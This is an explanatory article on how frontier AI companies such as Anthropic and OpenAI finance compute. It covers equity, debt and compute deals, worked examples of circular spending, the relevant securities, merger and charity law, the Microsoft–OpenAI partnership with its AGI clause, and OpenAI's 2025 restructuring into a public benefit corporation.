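# Governance of large financing and partnership deals in frontier AI companies

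## What these deals are made of

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) focus almost entirely on building these models, while Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business build them inside much larger groups. Training and running the models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute". Since Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, frontier AI companies have paid for much of their compute through very large deals with cloud providers, chip makers, lenders, investment funds and governments. Often the same party supplies both the money and the computers. The governance of these deals concerns who gains a claim on a frontier AI company and who gains a say in what it does.

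### Why the money comes from outside

The accounts Anthropic published in autumn 2026, before it sold shares to the public, show revenue of $16.3 billion and compute spending of $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion of the compute money on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude.

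So serving customers covers its own costs, and the strain comes from what a company must buy ahead of its sales. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Its updated prospectus put its data centre commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which cites Fortune. The research firm Sacra puts third-quarter revenue at just under $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales at that pace. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months. Revenue over the same months was thirteen times that of a year earlier, and anyone who finances the gap is betting that such growth will continue for some time.

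Even very large companies can need outside capital. Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B* reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to raise $80 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet expected to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on capital projects in a single year.

The money comes from many kinds of investors and lenders. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, announced in May 2026, included asset managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, the Singaporean state investor Temasek, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and three makers of memory chips (Anthropic, 2026). Cloud providers supplied $15 billion of the total, which they had promised earlier. Banks and private credit firms also lend, mostly with chips and buildings as collateral. The public has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since they began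 trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

Several of these are *strategic investors*, meaning they are also the company's suppliers, customers or competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each a supplier, customer and competitor of Anthropic, which told prospective shareholders that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026).

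### The instruments

An *ordinary share* gives its holder part of the company's value after debts are paid, and usually one vote on shareholder matters such as electing directors. Holders of *preferred shares*, the usual form in private funding rounds, are paid before ordinary shareholders when the company is sold or wound up.

*Non-voting shares* give their holders a claim on a company's value but little or no vote. Holders of Anthropic's Class N shares, for example, can generally vote only where the law requires it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Votes can also come with almost no money behind them, as with the single special share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The percentage of a company that an investor owns is therefore a poor guide to how much control it has. Fortune (2026) calculates that Google's stake of roughly 14% in Anthropic,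 which a contract caps at 15%, is worth about $135 billion at the May valuation.

A *convertible note* is a loan that can turn into shares. Until then, the holder earns interest and is repaid before shareholders if the company fails. If the company does well, the holder can convert the loan and share in the gain. The conversion price matters most. Anthropic's financing agreement with the chip maker Broadcom includes a term for conversion at 85% of the market price. At that price, $85 of debt becomes $100 of shares, and the other shareholders bear the $15 difference.

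Converting loans into stock can also shift control of a company. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025 and turned to two lenders that already owned about a quarter of its stock. The lenders obtained the right to convert their loans at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the previous funding round. Conversion would have raised their stake to about 85%. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the deal.

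A *warrant* is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Someone who holds warrants on 100 million shares at $10 each has a paper gain of $5 billion when the shares trade at $60, and can let the warrants lapse if the price never reaches $10. Either the supplier or the customer in a supply deal may issue warrants. AMD, a chip maker, gave them to its customer OpenAI.

Under a *revenue share*, one company pays another a fixed percentage of its sales, whether or not the payer makes a profit. At 20%, a company with $50 billion in sales and no profit owes $10 billion.

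A *compute commitment* is a contract to buy a set amount of computing capacity over several years, often payable whether or not the buyer uses it. Anthropic promised to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033 and must pay any shortfall. By contrast, Reuters found that Anthropic could leave most of its agreements with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $84.5 billion at the time, on 90 days' notice. Totals that include both kinds of contract combine money the buyer must pay with spending it can cancel. Investment totals can also include conditional money. Of the "up to $40 billion" that Google pledged to Anthropic in April 2026, Google paid $10 billion at once and tied the rest to milestones.

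Lenders often prefer to make the loan to a *special purpose vehicle*, a separate company set up to own and borrow against one asset, such as a data centre. If the project fails, they can seize the asset, but they have no claim on the parent company or a supplier unless that company has guaranteed the debt.

An *exclusive licence* is a right to use a technology that its owner agrees to grant to nobody else. Supply can also be exclusive, as when an AI company agrees to rent from only one cloud provider. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, describes a weaker restriction. In at least one partnership, the AI company had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first.

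A *board seat* lets an investor place a director on the body that hires the chief executive and approves major decisions. The director has a vote and owes loyalty to the company as a whole, even when the investor's interests differ. An *observer seat* gives access to meetings and papers without a vote, and generally without that duty of loyalty. Investors can also negotiate *consent rights*, which are vetoes over listed decisions. MPower's lenders won the right to name seven directors, a majority, and consent rights over new debt, mergers, the hiring and firing of managers, and any bankruptcy filing.

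### Circular spending, in numbers

*Circular spending* is an arrangement in which money invested in a company returns to the investor as payment for its products. Suppose a cloud provider pays $10 billion for a 10% stake in an AI company. The AI company spends $8 billion of it on the provider's cloud, and the provider spends $4 billion on the electricity, chips and staff that this work requires. The provider's net cash outlay is

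$10 billion − $8 billion + $4 billion = $6 billion,

and it still owns the whole 10%. Compare a pension fund that bought an identical stake on the same day and sells the AI company nothing.

| Stake is later worth | Cloud provider's result | Pension fund's result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$6 billion | −$10 billion |
| $10 billion | +$4 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion | +$14 billion | +$10 billion |

The provider finishes $4 billion ahead of the fund in every row because it earns that much profit on the cloud contract. It breaks even if the stake ends up worth $6 billion, so it can afford a price that would be reckless for the fund. A valuation set by a strategic investor is therefore weaker evidence of a company's worth than the same valuation set by an investor with nothing to sell. The provider's sales also rise by $8 billion, and a reader of its accounts may not realise that the provider's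 own cash paid for them.

The provider's real saving depends on what it would otherwise have done with its machines. If they would have stood idle, the outlay is $6 billion. If another customer would have paid $8 billion for the same capacity, the provider has given up that sale, and the stake has cost it the full $10 billion. Anthropic says demand exceeds the available compute, which favours the higher figure. FTC staff described circular spending as one way for cloud providers to reduce their potential losses.

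The deal gives the AI company $2 billion in cash it can spend as it likes and $8 billion of compute it needed anyway, but the company loses the freedom to buy that compute elsewhere.

### Four questions to ask of a deal

Who gains if the company succeeds? Who loses if it fails? Who can decide what the company does? Who can see the terms?

The people who gain from a deal, bear its losses and control its decisions are often different. In the invented deal, the provider gains from both its stake and the cloud contract. The losses reach beyond the two companies to the provider's shareholders and anyone who lent money for the data centres. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, observed that when a supplier guarantees a customer's debts, the individual lender is safer but the risk concentrates in the wider financial system. The provider may have great influence without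 holding any votes, because an AI company that runs on one supplier's machines cannot easily offend that supplier. Whether outsiders can see any of this depends largely on whether either company has listed its shares.

### What the law covers

**Disclosure.** American securities law imposes most disclosure duties on companies in public markets. A private company can raise billions from institutions and wealthy individuals without publishing its accounts or contracts. It usually files a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that lists the amount raised and its directors and senior officers, but not the commercial terms. A listed company must publish quarterly and annual accounts, report major contracts outside its ordinary business within four business days, and file its most important contracts, though it may black out sensitive details.

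A private company moves to the rules for public companies by filing an S-1 with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. It may first submit drafts in confidence, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but must make them public at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. The public filing can still be incomplete. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) noted that Anthropic's public filing of 26 October left out the total of its compute commitments. That total, $895.4 billion, appeared only in a later version.

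Terms sometimes become public earlier through a listed partner. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that Amazon's quarterly report records $8 billion of convertible notes in Anthropic and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. But a listed company only has to report what matters to its own shareholders, and a deal vital to an AI company may be minor for a partner the size of Amazon.

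**Merger control.** In the United States, buyers of voting shares above a certain value must notify the government and wait before completing the purchase. Non-voting shares and unconverted notes do not require notice, although converting them into voting shares can. The ban on acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition applies with or without notice. The European Union reviews deals that give a buyer "decisive influence" over a company. UK merger law has a lower threshold, *material influence*, which a minority stake can meet when it comes with a board seat or commercial dependence.

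**Charity law** matters here because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. A charity has no owners. It must use its assets for its stated purpose, may not pass its profits to insiders, and should receive fair value for anything it sells, including control of a business. State attorneys general enforce these duties, and members of the public can rarely sue. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions also forbid a nonprofit corporation without shareholders from merging with a public benefit corporation in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated.

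**Public benefit corporations.** A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh both shareholders' returns and a stated public purpose. In Delaware they must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic takes this form, as does OpenAI's business. The duty is broad and hard to enforce. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to help, so those people cannot sue to enforce it.

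Shareholders can sue if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's May valuation, 2% was worth $19.3 billion, so the listing made many more investors eligible to sue. The company must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

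Directors of an ordinary Delaware company that is selling control must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. MPower's other shareholders sued over the lenders' deal, and in July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that *Revlon* does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation. The board of an AI company with that legal form may therefore turn down a high bid for the sake of its mission, but it is equally protected from a *Revlon* claim if it hands control to a lender on terms that heavily dilute the other shareholders. The court did not decide whether a less strict form of scrutiny might apply instead.

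**AI safety laws.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and notify the state of serious incidents. The law (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) does not require disclosure of investors, loans or compute contracts. Its only reference to investors' interests is a clause that excludes a fall in the value of shares from what counts as damage.

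From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois go slightly further. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must give the state a list of everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a listed developer, the threshold is 50%. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* used the same thresholds before its final passage, and the signed law still requires ownership disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

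Neither state requires companies to disclose the terms of any deal, and neither statute expressly orders officials to publish the owners' names. OpenAI is still private, so it will have to name its large holders to the regulators. Anthropic listed six weeks before the laws take effect, so it has to name only an owner of half the company or more. Federal rules require holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves, but they exempt non-voting shares, and cloud providers have held much of their stake in Anthropic as non-voting shares.

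## Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the oldest of these large deals, and the two companies have rewritten it several times. Microsoft has promised OpenAI $13 billion since 2019. In return it has held, at different times, a share of OpenAI's profits, a share of its revenue, an exclusive licence to its technology and the sole right to rent computers to it. Microsoft has never had a vote on OpenAI's board.

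### The first agreements

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting $1 billion into a for-profit company that the original nonprofit had created a few months earlier. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the deal made Microsoft the only company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses. It also made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the only cloud on which OpenAI could run. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and made its largest commitment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

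The exclusive cloud term made the investment partly circular. Computing was OpenAI's largest cost and the company could buy it only from Microsoft, so much of Microsoft's money was bound to come back as Azure sales. Some of the 2023 money reportedly reached OpenAI as Azure credit rather than cash.

OpenAI's for-profit company limited what investors could earn, and any profit above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft's limit was reportedly $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Under the reported 2023 terms, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until its total reached $92 billion. If no other investor had to be paid first, OpenAI would have had to distribute

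$13 billion ÷ 0.75 + $79 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $179 billion

in profits before Microsoft hit the limit. OpenAI was losing money, so the cap had no effect on anyone's income at the time. It settled who would own an extreme success.

The revenue share paid out much sooner. Press reports put the rate at 20%, which neither company has confirmed. Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft* describes documents, obtained by the writer Ed Zitron, that show OpenAI paid Microsoft $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first nine months of 2025. Dividing by 20% suggests sales of about $2.5 billion and $4.3 billion, but OpenAI's real sales were probably higher because Microsoft was also paying OpenAI about 20% of what it earned from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and Ámbito describes the leaked 2025 figure as a net amount.

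### The AGI clause

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can match or beat people at most kinds of thinking. When OpenAI announced the 2019 deal, it said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft could keep using the older models but would have no commercial rights to the most valuable one, the AGI itself.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from year to year. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the nonprofit's board would judge whether a system met that definition. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of a commercial partner's hands, in line with the charter's aim that AGI should benefit everyone. But reasonable directors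 could disagree about whether a system qualified, and a great deal of money depended on the answer.

The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion. This tied the AGI clause to the profit cap, since Microsoft could not lose its licence until OpenAI had the means to pay it in full. Because the test measured potential profit, a system that outperformed people at most work could fail if competition drove prices down, while a narrower product with loyal customers might pass. Applying the test would still require a forecast, since the systems only had to be able to generate the profits.

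Later reports described the profit figure as a second trigger that needed Microsoft's agreement, alongside the board's power to declare AGI under the charter. That would explain why Microsoft still worried in 2025 that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Windows Central repeated claims that OpenAI had considered doing so based on an AI coding agent. OpenAI never made the declaration, but the possibility gave it bargaining power.

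### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company, and it owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors. Microsoft reportedly learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Investors and employees spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. The board refused, and late on Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the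 board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible. People who resign together usually scatter and lose pay, but these employees could move as a group to a company that already owned the computers they used and held a licence to the models they had built. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on by itself. Much of the money Microsoft had promised in January had reportedly not yet arrived, so OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for its future computing. The board was legally free to refuse the employees' demands, but doing so would have left OpenAI with almost no staff.

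Other pressures favored Altman's return. Many employees were loyal to him, and his departure put at risk a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and in which they were about to sell shares. Nadella said publicly that he would work with OpenAI whether or not Altman returned. The episode shows that a supplier with no vote could make one outcome much easier to reach than the others, but it does not prove that Microsoft chose OpenAI's chief executive.

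Microsoft received an observer seat on OpenAI's new board at the end of November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities were examining the partnership by then. Giving up the seat probably did little to weaken Microsoft's position, since its strength in November 2023 had come from its computers, its licence and its ability to hire.

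### The October 2025 agreement

The exclusive cloud term had begun to hurt OpenAI, which needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity and accepted a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new contract before going elsewhere. At the same time, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with Oracle and SoftBank.

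OpenAI also needed Microsoft's support to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Fortune reported that the 2019 partnership had restricted how OpenAI could raise capital. This gave Microsoft a say over OpenAI's legal form even though it had no vote. The negotiations took nearly a year.

OpenAI (2025) announced the result on 28 October. Microsoft exchanged its capped claim on profits for about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth around $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. The new shares had no cap and were already worth $43 billion more than the $92 billion maximum Microsoft could reportedly have earned under the old claim. The comparison is imperfect, because the $92 billion would have been paid in cash over many years and the shares could lose value. Still, anything above the old cap would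 have gone to the nonprofit, which gave up that right for a 26% stake.

Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It gave up its right of first refusal and any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware.

OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, because an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any such declaration. The announcement did not say who would choose the panel or how it would decide. In February 2026, the two companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

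The panel's verdict could still save OpenAI billions of dollars a year at Microsoft's expense. If the panel confirmed AGI, the revenue share would end, and so would Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it could otherwise keep until 2030.

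### Amazon's $50 billion

The October terms required API products that OpenAI developed with other companies to run on Azure but let its other products run on any cloud, a distinction that soon caused trouble.

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI agreed to buy $100 billion of computing over eight years from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in addition to a $38 billion contract from November 2025. Amazon therefore expected new sales worth twice its investment, as well as shares in OpenAI. AWS would also distribute Frontier, OpenAI's service for companies building and running AI agents, and the two companies would develop a system for running such agents on Amazon's cloud.

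An agent of this kind is "stateful", meaning that it keeps its memory, files and tools from one step to the next. An ordinary API request is "stateless", because the model returns an answer and keeps nothing. In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon deal, OpenAI and Microsoft said that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud for stateless access to OpenAI's models. This left OpenAI room to argue that the system it was building with Amazon was a different product. But an agent works by sending repeated requests to a model, so a customer who rents the agent on AWS is in effect using the model there too. If the exclusivity covered only ordinary API requests, it would lose much of its value as customers moved to agents.

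The Financial Times reported that Microsoft was weighing legal action over a possible breach of contract, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. A lawsuit would have been awkward for both companies, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and Microsoft was its largest outside investor and main supplier. They renegotiated instead.

### The April 2026 amendment

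OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April. OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, but they still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap.

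The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and the Financial Times reported that the companies had scrapped it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

The table sets out how the main terms changed. The figures for the profit cap and the revenue share come from press reports.

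| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's claim on value | Share of profits up to $92 billion | About 27% of the shares, no cap | Same shares, diluted by new investors |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, pre-AGI only | Exclusive until AGI, access through 2032 regardless | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can run | Azure only; from January 2025 Microsoft had first refusal | API products on Azure, others anywhere | Any cloud, but Azure first |
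| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI, with a profit test from 2023 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | No longer relevant |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of sales | 20% until the panel verifies AGI | 20% through 2030, with a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of some sales | Unchanged | None |

Microsoft's largest concession was giving up exclusivity. Companies that wanted OpenAI's models through a big cloud provider previously had to use Azure, but they can now use AWS or Google Cloud. The revenue share partly offsets this loss because it also covers OpenAI's sales on those rival clouds, according to the Financial Times. When a customer moves to Amazon, Microsoft still receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue from that customer until its payments reach the cap.

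OpenAI gave up its income from Microsoft's sales of its models, along with the chance to end the revenue share by reaching AGI. That chance had been worth less since October, because OpenAI could no longer use it to cut Microsoft off from new models before 2032 and could not declare AGI alone. An expert dispute over whether OpenAI had reached AGI would also have been a serious problem with the company about to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $852 billion or more, because investors would not have known how long it would owe Microsoft a fifth of its sales.

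The loss of the clause matters beyond the two companies' finances because it was the only term in the partnership under which a change in AI capability would have changed who could use the technology. Calendar dates have replaced it. The clause was always a doubtful safeguard, since those who could invoke it also stood to gain from doing so, but no other published term serves its purpose. Microsoft's licence through 2032 covers systems of any capability, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the October announcement did not define.

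### The revenue share over one quarter

OpenAI's sales for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026 were reportedly about $10 billion. Suppose that the rate really is 20%, that it applies to every sale on every cloud, and that OpenAI had not yet reached the cap. It would then owe Microsoft

20% × $10 billion = $2 billion

for the quarter.

Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the same three months, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). On these assumptions, about $8 billion of it was for cloud computing and other services. OpenAI's bill from Microsoft was roughly as large as everything it collected from customers, so new investors and lenders had to cover the cost of its staff and other suppliers.

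The size of the cap therefore matters, and neither company has published it. OpenAI calls it a "total cap", but a person familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that it was probably annual. If OpenAI's sales stayed flat at $10 billion a quarter, its payments for the 17 quarters from October 2026 to the end of 2030 would total $34 billion. A lower limit on payments over that period would save OpenAI money even without growth, and the saving would rise with sales.

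### What Microsoft's accounts disclose

Because OpenAI is private, much of what the public knows about its finances comes from Microsoft. GeekWire noted that Microsoft first stated the size of its commitment, $13 billion, in its report for the quarter ending September 2024. That was more than five years after its first investment.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, records $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, and $6.0 billion still owed by OpenAI at the end of the year. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to about 25%, and it had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised. Its revenue from OpenAI that year was about twice what it had invested over seven years, so OpenAI must have paid most of it with money from customers and other investors. The Next Web's *Microsoft's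 AI business is booming*, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI accounts for most of Microsoft's AI business.

Microsoft's next quarterly report recorded $10 billion in sales to OpenAI for July to September, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total sales and about two thirds more than the average quarter of the year before. At the end of September, its stake in OpenAI was down to 24%, and OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion. That debt equals about 66 days of sales to OpenAI, slightly longer than the 30 to 60 days that Microsoft generally allows its customers. It is weak evidence that OpenAI had difficulty paying, because it could reflect sales that rose during the quarter or a revenue share that OpenAI pays in arrears.

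Microsoft has much more at risk in future sales. At the end of December 2025 it had $625 billion of signed contracts for work it had not yet done, and about $281 billion of this (45%) came from OpenAI, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft's OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose the value of its shares and probably some of what OpenAI owed it, and would have to find new customers for the data centres it had built to serve the contract. Finding them would be easy while computing is scarce, but expensive if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed.

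Microsoft's accounts omit information an outsider would need to judge the deal. Microsoft does not break down either the $24.1 billion or the $10 billion into cloud services and revenue share. The split matters because revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to earn, while cloud sales require chips, buildings and electricity. The annual report's note on OpenAI also omits what it cost Microsoft to earn the money.

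Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on OpenAI for the year to June 2026, after net losses of $4.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the two years before. The gain came mostly from the October 2025 restructuring, not from OpenAI's business. When a company issues new shares at a high price, an existing investor ends up with a smaller percentage of a company that has much more cash. Suppose an investor holds 30% of a company with net assets of $10 billion. If new investors put in $20 billion and the holding drops to 25%, the investor's portion of the net assets rises from $3 billion to $7.5 billion. It may then book a gain of $4.5 billion although the company has not earned anything.

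Each period, Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI were wound up and its net assets paid out at book value, then records the change from the previous period as income or loss. It uses this method because its rights in a winding-up don't match its percentage of the shares.

This makes it hard to infer OpenAI's results from Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Commentators inferred that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion, as Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* explained. That figure is $3.1 billion divided by 27%. Dividing by 32.5%, Microsoft's stake before the recent funding rounds, gives $9.5 billion. Neither calculation accounts for tax or for Microsoft's special rights in a winding-up.

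## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its charitable foundation

On 28 October 2025, investors' capped claims on OpenAI's profits became ordinary shares, and the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake in the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. It also received a right to more shares later and a special class of share that lets it choose the company's directors.

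### From research charity to controlling owner

When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the US Internal Revenue Service that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It planned no joint ventures with for-profit companies and no commercial products, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. Charities may change their plans if they report the change, and a nonprofit lawyer quoted in the article said OpenAI had done so.

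After OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit did very little itself. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024, when investors valued the for-profit company at $157 billion, the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million.

OpenAI argued for the restructuring by saying that its founders had not foreseen needing "hundreds of billions of dollars of compute". A cap on investors' returns makes sums of that size harder to raise, because investors risk losing everything and give up the rare large gains that would compensate for that risk. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the Foundation's board, added that the change gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, the nonprofit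 was last in line to be paid and might have waited decades for any money.

OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also reviewed the plan because OpenAI holds charitable assets in his state. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the new plan.

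When the deal closed, current and former employees and other investors owned 47% of OpenAI Group, and the Foundation and Microsoft owned the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Dividing a very large success

If investors' and employees' total earnings were capped at a hypothetical $400 billion, the nonprofit would receive everything above that amount under the old terms. Microsoft's limit alone was reportedly $92 billion. Under the new terms, the Foundation receives 26% of the total from the first dollar. The table ignores new investors and the Foundation's right to extra shares.

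| OpenAI's eventual value | Nonprofit, old terms | Foundation, new terms | Everyone else, old terms | Everyone else, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion | $300 billion | $222 billion |
| $500 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion | $400 billion | $370 billion |
| $1 trillion | $600 billion | $260 billion | $400 billion | $740 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $400 billion | $3.7 trillion |

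The two arrangements pay the charity the same amount when

V − $400 billion = 0.26 × V, so V = $400 billion ÷ 0.74 ≈ $541 billion.

The charity does better on the new terms below the break-even value and on the old terms above it. That value would be about $270 billion if the caps added up to only $200 billion.

Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025, so on these assumptions the Foundation's $130 billion of shares looks slightly better than the $100 billion it would have received if OpenAI had stopped growing that day. But the old claim could not fall below zero and had no upper limit, so it was worth more than $100 billion to anyone who thought OpenAI might become far more valuable. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argues similarly that the nonprofit had previously held the bulk of the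 profit interests.

OpenAI responds by pointing to the extra shares the Foundation could receive through a warrant. The warrant pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares grows with the excess. A tenfold rise from a $500 billion valuation would put the company at about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares, so the warrant adds nothing in any row of the table.

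The warrant could add a great deal if OpenAI were worth $10 trillion. The old terms would have given the nonprofit $9.6 trillion, while its 26% stake would be worth $2.6 trillion before the warrant. If the warrant's exercise price is the tenfold price, as OpenAI's description suggests, exercising it cannot push the other owners' shares below that price. Those shares would be worth at least 74% of $5 trillion, or $3.7 trillion, so the Foundation would have at most $6.3 trillion, however many shares the warrant covered.

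OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. California's consent relied on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Neither California nor Delaware put a value on the nonprofit's old claim in the documents they released, so outsiders cannot check whether the exchange was fair. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* listed the fairness of the deal among the questions the negotiations had left open.

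### The conditions set by Delaware and California

California's conditions are in a signed agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October 2025. Delaware attached its own conditions to a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. The two sets largely overlap, but California's is more detailed.

**Appointing and removing directors.** The Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them. The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit. California also lists decisions that need the Foundation's written approval:

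- changing the company's governance guidelines or its stated mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more of the special Class N shares
- creating other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares issued in acquisitions
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

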